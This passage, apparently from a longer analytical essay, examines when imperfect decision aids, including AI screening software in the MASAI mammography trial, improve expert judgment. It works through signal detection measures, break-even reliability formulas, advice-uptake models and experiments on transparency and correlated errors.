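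The agency then tested the software with controllers. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) used the formula for overall accuracy with a different set of non-events, and calculated an accuracy of 62 percent for settings meant to match the version then in service. They planned to give eight controllers versions with accuracies from 60 to 86 percent, but because of a set-up error, the main settings performed worse than the version in service.

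Each controller worked alone at two displays and was too busy to use the warnings when they appeared only on the secondary one, so those runs are close to an unaided baseline. When the warnings also appeared on the main radar display, the average time between a poor altitude instruction and its correction fell by more than half. But observers judged that controllers were somewhat less aware of the traffic, because they tended to react to warnings instead of searching for conflicts themselves. Controllers also complained when the old version of the software filled the radar display with lower-priority yellow alerts. The experiment was small and only half of its runs went mostly as intended, but it gives some evidence that software below either threshold, at least by Willems and colleagues' way of counting, can help experts.

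### An aid whose flags are mostly false

Breast cancer screening is a stronger test of whether an aid can help when most of its flags are false, because fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without an AI system. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 while two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 percent and could mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the unmarked images first.

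The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), show that screening with the software caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software also reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

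Most of the software's flags were nevertheless false. The interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, gives the number of cancers at each risk level among 39,690 examinations the software scored. The table below compares two possible alarms, a score of 10 and the special flag, with an alarm that never sounds.

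| | Score of 10 | Riskiest 1 percent | Silent alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged | 2,875 | 490 | 0 |
| Cancers among them | 208 | 136 | 0 |
| Cancers not flagged | 36 | 108 | 244 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% | 28% | no alarms |
| Hit rate | 85% | 56% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.2% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| d' | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

These figures include only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so some flags counted as false may have been correct, but there can't be enough of them to change the figures much. In the full trial, 3,800 examinations scored 10. Even if those examinations had included every cancer that emerged in that group, at screening or in the following two years, 89 percent of the flags would still have been false.

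Ranking the three alarms by overall accuracy puts them in the wrong order, with the silent one first. Overall accuracy would also have hidden the software's benefit in the trial. With both missed cancers and false positives counted as errors, screening was right for 98.4 percent of women in each group, although radiologists with the software found 338 cancers and those without it found 262. The 76 extra cancers barely changed the accuracy because almost all the women were healthy. The choice of measure therefore matters when judging the user and aid together, as well as when judging the aid alone.

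A predictive value of 7 percent sounds poor, but about 0.6 percent of all the women screened with the software had a cancer that radiologists found. A score of 10 therefore made cancer about 12 times as likely as average. Whether that justifies a response depends on what the response costs. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average when

positive predictive value > C / (C + B),

where C is the cost of acting needlessly and B is the benefit of acting on a real event. If a missed event is 20 times as costly as a needless check, for example, alarms are worth checking as long as more than 1 in 21 is true, or about 5 percent.

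In the Swedish trial, the main burden of a false score of 10 was a second reading. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, so the second readings took roughly 17 minutes for each cancer found in the high-risk group. Radiologists also dismissed most of the special flags, calling back 189 of the 490 flagged women for further tests. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Across the full trial, there were 772 false positives with the software and 765 without it.

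Low predictive value was sometimes harmful in mammography. Lång and colleagues note that an older generation of software for marking suspicious areas increased false positives and the associated costs, and that its use in screening could not be justified. This software also marked far more areas than there were cancers, but its users did not reject enough of the false marks to make it worthwhile.

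We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the flags. Radiologists also knew which examinations the software had scored as low risk, and those scores were very informative, since radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues showed them the scores in the hope that they would be more cautious about calling women back when risk was low and more suspicious when it was high. Using the software also changed how many people read each mammogram. The trial therefore tested the whole arrangement, and compared it with reading by two radiologists, a more demanding baseline than reading by one.

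## How much a weaker or stronger aid can add

Anyone who knows the sensitivity (d') of both the user and the aid can calculate how well the two could do together and compare that with how well they actually do.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an alarm and the operator it alerts as one detection system made up of two imperfect detectors. Robinson and Sorkin, also in 1985, worked out how the operator should respond to the alarm. In their contingent criterion model, the operator sees both the raw evidence and the aid's yes or no, and uses one criterion when the aid sounds an alarm and another when it stays silent.

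### How an ideal user shifts her criterion

Put the user's evidence on a scale whose zero lies midway between the average for events and the average for non-events. At each point on the scale, the likelihood ratio is how many times more often events produce that much evidence than non-events do. An ideal user responds yes when this ratio exceeds

β = (odds against an event) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

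If the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread, this criterion is c = ln β / d', where d' is the user's own sensitivity.

The aid's answer changes the odds, so it also changes β. After an alarm, the user should multiply β by the aid's false alarm rate divided by its hit rate. After silence, she should multiply it by (1 − false alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate).

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which the user and the aid both have a d' of 1. Events and non-events are equally common, and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The aid has a slightly liberal criterion, so it flags 79 percent of events and 42 percent of non-events.

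| Situation | β | Criterion on the evidence scale |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| After an alarm | 0.27 | −1.32 |
| After silence | 1.37 | 0.31 |

On about half of the trials, the user's evidence lies between −1.32 and 0.31, and she gives the same answer as the aid. Outside that range, her evidence is strong enough for her to overrule the aid. She catches 88 percent of events with or without the aid, but using it lowers her false alarm rate from 58 to 45 percent and raises her d' from 1 to 1.3.

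The ratio between the two values of β depends only on the aid, not on the user's skill or the consequences of errors. The user should not shift her criterion at all for a useless aid, and should shift it infinitely far for a perfect one. But a less sensitive user should move her criterion further along the scale for the same aid, because c is ln β divided by the user's d'.

### The most an aid can add

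Suppose the aid passed on its evidence itself instead of a yes or no. The ideal user would then add the two amounts of evidence together, after multiplying each by the d' of its source. The average of this sum is higher for events than for non-events by dH² + dA², where dH is the user's d' and dA is the aid's. Its standard deviation is √(dH² + dA²). Dividing the first by the second gives the sensitivity of the pair:

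d' of the pair = √(dH² + dA²).

This formula assumes that the user and the aid err independently. If they tend to err on the same cases, the aid adds less.

A yes-or-no aid can't reach this upper bound because its answer leaves out how strong its evidence was. To find out how close it can come, Meyer and Kuchar tried many settings of the aid's criterion for each combination of sensitivities. They had a simulated user respond ideally to each setting, and kept the best result. A simple formula closely matched the results:

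d' of the pair ≈ √(dH² + dA² − 0.3 × dH × dA).

The table below gives their results for a user with a d' of 1. Working alone, she is right 69 percent of the time if she is unbiased and events and non-events are equally common.

| Aid's d' | Aid alone right | Upper bound | Approximation | Computed best d' | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 71% |
| 1 | 69% | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 74% |
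| 2 | 84% | 2.24 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 85% |

The weakest aid adds between one and two percentage points even when the user makes the best possible use of it. The strongest adds about 16 points, but the user and the aid together are less than one point better than the aid alone. The pair outperforms its better member by the widest margin when the two are about equally sensitive.

When the aid's d' is less than 0.3 of the user's, the approximation gives a result below the user's own d', because the term it subtracts is larger than the one the aid adds. This is an artefact of fitting one simple curve to all the cases, not a break-even point, since ideal use of an aid can't do harm. With an aid at exactly 0.3 of the user's d', a direct calculation still gives a gain of about 3 percent. The formula's result is never more than about 1 percent below the user's d'.

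A more serious limitation, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* points out, is that the formula assumes the aid's criterion is well chosen. Sorkin and Woods found that designers usually set an alarm to optimise its own hit and false alarm rates, and that this setting is not the best for the alarm and operator together.

An extreme criterion can remove most of the benefit of a good aid. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave students two aids, each with a d' of 2.3. One had a hit rate of 87 percent and a false alarm rate of 13 percent. The other had such a low criterion that it flagged 99.6 percent of events but also 65 percent of non-events. A user with a d' of 1 who made ideal use of the aid would reach a joint d' of about 2.3 with the first but only about 1.4 with the second. The approximation gives 2.4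 for both.

### Too much weight and too little

Real users may shift their criterion by the wrong amount. Meyer and Kuchar measure this by dividing the gap between the user's two criteria, in units of ln β, by the ideal gap. A ratio of 0 means the user ignores the aid, and a ratio of 1 means she uses it ideally. Above 1 she trusts it too much, and as the ratio grows she comes closer to copying its answers.

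The next table shows how often a user with a d' of 1 is right at several values of this ratio when the aid is unbiased and events and non-events are equally common.

| Aid alone right | Ignores the aid (0) | Half the ideal shift (0.5) | Ideal shift (1) | Three times the ideal shift (3) | Copies the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.1% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 66.9% | 59.9% |
| 69% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 74.2% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
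| 84% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 84.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A user who gives the weak aid too little weight loses almost nothing, since half the ideal shift still yields about three quarters of the small gain. Giving it too much weight is worse, because the gain disappears at about twice the ideal shift, and beyond that she does worse than she would alone. The two better aids leave her no worse off at any ratio, because even copying them outright would make her at least as accurate as she is alone.

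In this model, an aid can harm its user only if it is less sensitive than she is and she gives it too much weight. The break-even point depends on that weight. A user who weights every aid ideally gains from any aid that is better than chance, but one who copies the aid needs it to be as good as she is just to break even.

How much an aid with 70 percent reliability helps therefore depends on how accurate the user is alone. Someone with a d' of 1 could reach about 75 percent accuracy with the aid. If she simply copied it, she would be right 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than alone. Someone with a d' of 3 is right 93 percent of the time alone. Using the aid ideally would raise her accuracy to 94 percent, but shifting three times as far as is ideal would lower it to about 92 percent, and copying the aid would lower it to 70 percent.

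### How close people come to ideal use

Most measurements of how well people use such aids come from experiments by Megan Bartlett, Jason McCarley and their colleagues. In the 2017 study, Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 adults across three experiments to judge whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The dominant colour made up about 52 percent of each image. Participants did 100 scored trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time (a d' of 3). The experimenters told them how accurate the aid was, and participants saw after every trial whether they had been right.

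People were right about 84 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the aid, but they would have done better by copying its answers. Their sensitivity (d') rose by 0.54 on average with the aid. Ideal use of its yes-or-no answers would have added another 0.69, so they got about 44 percent of the possible gain.

In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. This should have helped people more than a plain yes or no, but they showed no sign of using it. Awarding points for correct answers in one of these experiments did not clearly help either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) then presented the strength of the evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, words, or words with a visual display. People used the aid about equally inefficiently in every format.

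The participants in 2017 shifted their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Their average criterion was −0.54 after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other, while the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call this a "sluggish" version of the contingent criterion strategy.

Small shifts can explain only part of the shortfall. Bartlett and McCarley's figures imply an average d' of roughly 2.2 alone and 2.7 with the aid, but a user who consistently shifted half as far as the ideal would have reached about 3.0. Some people may have given the aid much less weight than others did, or changed how they used it from trial to trial.

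Another explanation fitted the data about equally well. People may make up their own minds first and, when they disagree with the aid, switch to its answer with some fixed probability, however sure they are. Bartlett and McCarley thought this less plausible because it fitted only if that probability varied between people across the whole range from 0 to 1. The two explanations imply different break-even points. A user who shifts her criterion overrules the aid mainly when her own evidence is strong, so she can gain from an aid that is less accurate than she is. A user who switches at random ends up with an accuracy between her unaided accuracy and the aid's, so she breaks even only when those two are equal.

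More realistic tasks have given worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley had people look for knives in X-ray images of luggage with a 93 percent reliable aid. People's performance best matched the least efficient of the models they compared, in which the user settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. This held when they varied the timing of the aid's answer, how certain people were about what the target would look like, and how common knives were. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports similarly inefficient use of an aid for comparing faces.

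### Weak aids and strong aids

Douer and Meyer varied the sensitivity of both the user and the aid. They asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors and reject items that looked too long. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. The experimenters set the overlap so that an ideal observer would have a d' of either 1 or 2.3. Each student worked with two aids, one with a d' of 1 and the other with a d' of 2.3, which showed a red or green light for each item. The first 50 trials with each aid were practice, and the next 50 counted.

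| User's d' | Aid's d' | Ideal joint d' | Observed joint d' | Ideal gap between criteria | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The gap between criteria is measured here as a distance on the evidence scale. Students gave the aid too little weight in every combination except the third, and the error was largest when a weak user had a strong aid. Students in that combination doubled their nominal d' but would have done even better by following the light and ignoring the items.

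In the third combination, the students' joint d' was 2.1, lower than the 2.3 they could in theory have reached alone. The weak aid may have harmed their performance, but Douer and Meyer did not measure how the students did without an aid. A student who misjudges lengths or applies her criterion inconsistently would fall short of 2.3 even alone. Overtrust is not an obvious explanation, because on average these students gave the aid the ideal weight, though some may have trusted it too much and others too little.

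Other experiments also found that people use good aids least efficiently. People came close to ideal use of Bartlett and McCarley's 60 percent reliable aid but fell far short with the 96 percent reliable one. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid, and the experimenters varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance fell furthest below the ideal with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task, apparently because people did not increase their reliance enough when the aid was better or when they needed it more.

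Bartlett (2018) explains in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that the ideal strategy comes closer to ignoring an aid as the aid gets worse, so people who neglect all aids look efficient with a poor one. With the 60 percent aid, an ideal user would improve only from a d' of 2.2, roughly the unaided average in the 2017 experiments, to 2.24. An ordinary experiment would not detect so small a gain, so the lack of improvement with this aid does not show that people misused it.

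In this model, a weak aid can do harm only if people give it too much weight. Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments found that people do overweight aids that are worthless or nearly so. In two studies of a simulated production task, participants kept responding to a red or green warning light even when it was unrelated to the state of the system. In a 1974 experiment by Ingleby, people listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. They mostly gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly valid they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone was still a better source than the cue.

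All this suggests that people adjust to an aid's quality, but not enough. To see what that could do to the break-even point, consider the extreme case of users who don't adjust at all. Suppose they always shift their criterion by 0.57 in each direction, about the average in Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments. With an unbiased aid and equally common events and non-events, they would break even at these points:

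| User's d' | User alone right | Break-even reliability | Aid's d' at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69% | 57% | 0.35 |
| 2.2 | 86% | 65% | 0.76 |
| 3.0 | 93% | 70% | 1.03 |

The break-even reliability varies by 13 percentage points, but in each row the aid's d' at that point is about 0.35 times the user's. A threshold near 70 percent is therefore quite possible for skilled users on an easy task, though it would be too high for less sensitive users. The 0.35 figure is only an illustration. The less weight users gave weak aids, the lower their break-even point would be.

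The model also assumes that the aid leaves the user's own sensitivity unchanged. Meyer and Kuchar mention evidence that people may examine a case more carefully after an alert, and note that an aid can increase or reduce its user's workload. In the gauge experiment, under this assumption, a shift of 0.57 in response to the voice prone to false alarms would have raised the students' d' from 3.03 to about 3.2. It fell to 2.04 instead, so the assumption failed unless their shift was much larger.

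## How accepting and rejecting advice sets the break-even point

People may reach their own answer first and sometimes switch when the aid disagrees, rather than shifting a criterion. In that case, the aid's effect depends on how often they switch when it is right and when it is wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models yes-or-no decisions this way. It calls the two switching rates the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Those names already describe how an aid responds to events and non-events, so uptake of correct advice (C) and uptake of wrong advice (W) are clearer. Both rates count only cases where the user's own answer differs from the aid's. The model assumes she never changes an answer the aid agrees with.

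If the user alone is right with probability h, and the aid with probability a, she can end up right in three ways:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both are right | h × a |
| The user is right, the aid is wrong, and she keeps her answer | h × (1 − a) × (1 − W) |
| The user is wrong, the aid is right, and she switches | (1 − h) × a × C |

Joint accuracy is the sum of the three. Multiplying h by a, and so on, assumes that the user and the aid err independently.

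### The break-even condition

Berger and colleagues use this formula to compare two ways of combining people with AI. They do not work out a break-even point, but one follows directly. Advice corrects a mistake with probability (1 − h) × a × C and spoils a right answer with probability h × (1 − a) × W. The user breaks even when these are equal, and rearranging gives

a / (1 − a) = h / (1 − h) × W / C.

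The aid breaks even when its odds of being right equal the user's odds of being right, multiplied by the rate at which she accepts wrong advice and divided by the rate at which she accepts correct advice.

On average, the people in Berger and colleagues' data took up 34 percent of correct advice and 20 percent of wrong advice, so the ratio is 0.59. With those rates, the break-even points are:

| User alone right | Odds of the user being right | Break-even odds for the aid | Break-even reliability |
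|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.88 | 47% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.37 | 58% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.35 | 70% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 5.29 | 84% |

The familiar 70 percent figure therefore applies only to people who are correct about 80 percent of the time on their own.

Users who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice accept both equally often, so the ratio is 1 and they need an aid as accurate as they are to break even. Users who accept correct advice more often than wrong advice can gain from an aid that is less accurate than they are. If an aid's mistakes were more persuasive than its correct answers, its users would need an aid more accurate than they are.

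The 47 percent figure shouldn't be taken literally. On a task where both answers are equally common, an aid with that accuracy would do worse than a coin toss. The formula can give a break-even point this low because even a random objection could prompt a user to look again and correct some mistakes, but people probably wouldn't keep taking objections from such a poor aid seriously.

The formula plausibly explains the gauge experiment, in which students working alone were right on about 93 percent of trials. At the average uptake rates, they would have needed an aid that was right 89 percent of the time to break even, and one that was right 60 percent of the time would have lowered their accuracy to about 87 percent. Students with the voice prone to false alarms actually got about 82 percent right, as would happen if they switched to the voice's answer in a third of all disagreements, whether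 it was right or wrong.

For such skilled users, a constant shift in criterion gave a much lower break-even point of 70 percent. The gap arises because, with fixed uptake rates, a skilled user defers to the aid as often as a novice would, even when her own evidence is strong. The two models hardly differ for weak users. For someone who is right 69 percent of the time, the break-even point is about 57 percent in both.

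### Willingness to take advice

Berger and colleagues separately measure how well a person distinguishes correct from wrong advice and how willing she is to accept advice in general. They use signal detection theory, with correct advice as the event to detect. Uptake rates of 34 percent for correct advice and 20 percent for wrong advice indicate a marked reluctance to switch and a d' of only 0.43, where d' measures the ability to distinguish the two.

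The next table keeps that d' of 0.43 and varies only how willing the user is to switch, for a user who is right 70 percent of the time without an aid. The last two columns show the change in her accuracy, in percentage points, with a good aid and a poor one.

| Willingness to switch | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Break-even reliability | Change with a 77% aid | Change with a 50% aid |
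|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10% | 4% | 50% | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 58% | +4.6 | −1.9 |
| Neutral | 58% | 42% | 62% | +6.8 | −5.7 |
| Very high | 89% | 78% | 67% | +7.9 | −14.1 |

Reluctant users have the lowest break-even point because they switch only when the advice seems especially convincing. They also gain the least from a good aid. A low break-even point therefore doesn't show that people are using an aid well, and someone choosing an aid also needs to know how much users gain above that point and lose below it.

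### How good are the estimates?

Berger and colleagues reanalysed 10 datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Some were doctors diagnosing skin lesions or growths seen during a colonoscopy. Others judged whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether book and beer reviews were positive, or whether an offender would be arrested again. The AI systems were right between 52 and 87 percent of the time, and 77 percent on average.

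The AI contradicted the person correctly in 21 percent of cases and incorrectly in 13 percent. At the average uptake rates, advice corrected about 7 percent of decisions and spoiled about 3 percent. People were reluctant to switch, but the advice still improved their decisions overall because most of the advice that contradicted them was correct.

The uptake rates are rough estimates. In five of the source studies, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could see who changed their answer. But the colonoscopy specialists gave their second diagnosis at least two weeks after the first, and some would probably have changed their minds without any advice. In the other studies, different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer switching by comparing the groups. They set impossible values to zero, which could bias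 the averages.

Small errors in these rates can move the break-even point substantially. For a user who is right 70 percent of the time, the break-even reliability would be 51 percent if the user accepted 15 percent of wrong advice, and 63 percent if the user accepted 25 percent.

The assumption of independent errors is also false for these datasets. Berger and colleagues mainly propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately and letting a second person settle disagreements. In all 10 datasets, this was more accurate than giving advice. The second person was right 71 percent of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47 percent when the AI was wrong and the first person right. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so people and AI systems must have tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

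Berger and colleagues also examined whether the effect of advice depended on skill. In the five studies that tested the same people with and without advice, they divided participants into three equal groups by unaided accuracy. All three groups did better with advice. Sorting people by their unaided scores tends to exaggerate the improvement of low scorers and understate that of high scorers, because luck helps produce both very high and very low scores. The high scorers' gain is therefore more convincing, and it means that the AI systems were on average above the break-even point even for that group.

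Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how willing they were to take advice or how well they judged it, even though low performers need it more. If skilled and unskilled people respond to advice alike, the break-even point rises with skill about as steeply as the formula predicts.

### Do people stop following a bad aid?

The formula treats the uptake rates as fixed, but a sensible user would stop switching to an aid's answers once she realised its reliability was below her break-even point. Whether people do this depends partly on how their behaviour changes as an aid gets worse.

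Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators’ blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, pooled 68 data points from eight publications to measure how an aid's reliability affects whether people follow it. They counted only "blind" compliance and reliance, in which people followed the aid without checking the underlying information. In every experiment, people had another task to do at the same time. When the share of alarms that were true rose by 10 percentage points, people blindly followed about 8 percentage points more of them. A similar rise in the share of silences that were correct went with about 9 points more blind reliance, and a similar rise in overall accuracy went with 8 points more following.

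These slopes are close to those of probability matching, in which someone follows a source about as often as it is right. Across the experiments, people blindly followed 45 percent of alarms and 64 percent of silences on average. Schuler's enlarged analysis of 22 studies gave a slightly shallower slope for alarms (7 points instead of 8) and the same slope for silences.

People follow less reliable aids less often, but the decline is gradual, and the pooled data show no sign of a reliability at which they stop. A user who can't judge individual pieces of advice would get the most cases right by switching to the aid's answer in every disagreement if the aid is more accurate than she is, and in none if it is less accurate. Matching is a compromise between always switching and never switching.

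Following a bad aid less often reduces the harm without changing the break-even point. Suppose someone is right 90 percent of the time alone and has an aid that is right 60 percent of the time. If she switches to its answer in every disagreement, her accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. If she switches in 60 percent of disagreements, regardless of whether the aid is right, it falls by 18 points. She would still need an aid that is right 90 percent of the time to break even, because she accepts correct and wrong advice at the same rate. To lower her break-even point, she would have to accept a larger share of the correct advice than of the wrong advice.

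### The "choice threshold"

Schuler nevertheless identifies a "choice threshold", at which people change from mostly following an aid blindly to mostly checking it. It is the point where the fitted line for blind following crosses the fitted line for checking. For alarms, the lines cross when about 70 percent of the alarms are true, and for silences when about 60 percent of the silences are correct. Schuler notes that the figure for alarms is close to Wickens and Dixon's 70 percent, and concludes that people check when they should. (The sentence explaining this has people following blindly when an aid's costs outweigh its benefits, which is the reverse of the data and presumably a slip.)

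The two figures are probably similar by coincidence, because Wickens and Dixon's is a break-even point in overall accuracy, whereas Schuler's is a positive predictive value and isn't based on a comparison with unaided performance. The evidence on checking is also limited, with three publications for alarms and two for silences.

Schuler's own analysis of when checking is worthwhile gives another reason for doubt. If a check always reveals the truth, a user should check an alarm when its positive predictive value lies between

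cost of checking / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

and

1 − cost of checking / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm).

Above the upper limit she should act on the alarm without checking, and below the lower limit she should ignore it. If the four values and costs in the denominators are equal, and the cost of a check is half of each, the limits are 25 and 75 percent. If the cost of a check is a tenth of each, they are 5 and 95 percent. The point at which people should stop checking therefore depends heavily on the cost of a check. A crossing near 70 percent may mean only that checks were moderately costly in the few experiments that measured them.

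Other researchers have also treated the 70 percent figure as a fact about behaviour. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the experimenters chose a 75 percent reliable aid partly because they expected, citing Wickens and Dixon, that people would be more likely to rely on an aid above 70 percent. But people can ignore an aid that is worth using, or use one that isn't.

Two experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) show how weakly people's behaviour can respond to an aid's errors. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, using an aid that recommended which way to turn. In the second experiment, the aid was always right on easy cases but wrong on 27 percent of moderate cases and 41 percent of hard ones. Students followed its advice on 81 percent of easy cases, 73 percent of moderate cases and 64 percent of hard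 ones. Between easy and hard cases, the aid's error rate therefore rose by 41 percentage points, while the rate at which students followed it fell by only 17.

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), students decided whether a school should close because of snow, using a forecast that led to the right decision either 70 or 90 percent of the time. They followed the 90 percent forecast on about 90 percent of days and the 70 percent forecast on about 82 to 85 percent, even though those with the 70 percent forecast estimated its error rate quite accurately afterwards.

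Neither result proves that people followed an aid they should have ignored. Pharmer and colleagues had no group without advice, so the students' break-even point is unknown. Short's students often had no information except the forecast. Someone in that position should always follow a forecast that is right 70 percent of the time, because following it on a random 70 percent of days would make her right only 58 percent of the time. Short calls it a calibration failure to follow a forecast more often than it is right, but for these students doing so was closer to the best strategy than matching its reliability would have been.

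### Showing the aid's reasoning

If the break-even point depends on how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, showing them how an aid reached its answer might lower the break-even point. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this transparency changes the effect of an aid's reliability. In the study, 193 people chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot the vehicle, and hazards on the route could change any of these.

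An aid recommended one of the vehicles. It was 65 percent reliable for half of the participants and 90 percent reliable for the rest. Everyone saw the aid's final score for each vehicle, but only half also saw which hazards went into the score and how much each had changed it. Participants with this fuller display could see when the aid had left out a hazard.

With the simpler display, people used correct advice from the 65 percent aid less than correct advice from the 90 percent aid. The fuller display removed that difference. It also raised the overall rate at which people accepted correct advice, and correctly judged the information behind it, from 88 to 94 percent.

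The fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice. People who had it rejected 76 percent of the wrong recommendations from the aid that was right 65 percent of the time, but only 65 percent of those from the aid that was right 90 percent of the time, perhaps because they looked less carefully at the more reliable aid's reasoning. The evidence for this difference is weak, since it appeared in one planned comparison but not in the overall analysis. If the difference is real, people accept a larger share of wrong advice as an aid becomes more reliable, which the formula omits because it uses fixed rates.

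If people use correct advice more often without accepting wrong advice more often, the break-even point should fall. The size of the drop can't be estimated from the experiment, because Gegoff and colleagues did not test people without an aid. Their acceptance rates also include missions on which the person would have chosen the recommended vehicle anyway, so they are not uptake rates. The 65 percent aid recommended the better vehicle more than 65 percent of the time, because the researchers counted any error in its information against its reliability, even if the error did not affect the choice.

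The same research group then varied the display and the advice separately. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students either no extra information, the simpler display or the fuller display. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Recommendations made choices faster and more accurate, but students became worse at noticing when the displayed information was wrong. The extra information significantly improved accuracy only when students also had recommendations.

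This suggests that the display did little to help people solve the problem themselves and mainly helped them decide what to do with advice. Without recommendations, the students examined the analysis more closely but did not choose significantly better. This counts against the idea that people would choose better if designers gave them the aid's analysis without its recommendation.

Other kinds of transparency have worked less well. In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of the students how confident the ship aid was in each recommendation. Its confidence was lower on the cases where it erred more, so the students could have used the ratings to decide when to overrule it. Students followed 76 percent of correct recommendations with the ratings and 75 percent without them. They also followed more of the wrong recommendations with the ratings (61 percent, compared with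 51 percent without them), though this difference was not statistically significant. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* likewise found that displaying the aid's confidence did not help people use it accurately, although explaining its calculations did.

Short showed students some of the weather data behind each forecast, such as temperature, humidity and wind direction. In the first experiment, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, and students made slightly less accurate decisions with the data than without it. Students could not use the data to detect a wrong forecast, so any student who overruled a forecast because of the data was guessing.

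In the second experiment, the data matched the snow that fell, so a student who understood them could have caught every consequential error. Students with the data followed the forecast less often, but their decisions were no more accurate. Short had not told them how the data corresponded to inches of snow, and they apparently could not work it out. About four in five students preferred the forecasts that came with data, and most thought those forecasts were more accurate, although both kinds were equally reliable.

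## When the user and the aid draw on the same evidence

The formulas for joint performance have so far assumed that the user and the aid err independently. That is unlikely when a radiologist and a computer program read the same X-ray, because a blurred image makes the case hard for both.

Amin and colleagues give an example of how much independent agreement can raise the chance that a diagnosis is correct. A disease affects 0.1 percent of patients. A doctor and an aid each flag 70 percent of the patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. If we know only that the doctor flagged a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If the aid also flagged the patient, using different evidence, the chance rises to 83.1 percent.

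Suppose instead that the aid uses exactly the same evidence as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients. Its flag adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5 percent. But if the doctor treats the flag as independent confirmation, she will believe that the chance is 83.1 percent, and may start a treatment that the patient very likely doesn't need. She has counted the same evidence twice, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. The aid is right about 99 percent of the time in both cases, so she can't work out from its reliability whether its flag is independent of her own evidence.

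### A model of overlap

Amin and colleagues model a user who has to estimate an unknown number. There are many cues, each a noisy reading of that number. The user and the aid each average the cues they have, and they may have some cues in common.

They measure capability by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors. Twice as many cues give twice the precision. The model has four quantities:

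- τ0, the precision of what the user knows before she sees any cues (the prior precision)
- τH, the precision of the user's cues
- τA, the precision of the aid's cues
- λ, the overlap, which is the share of the aid's cues that the user already has

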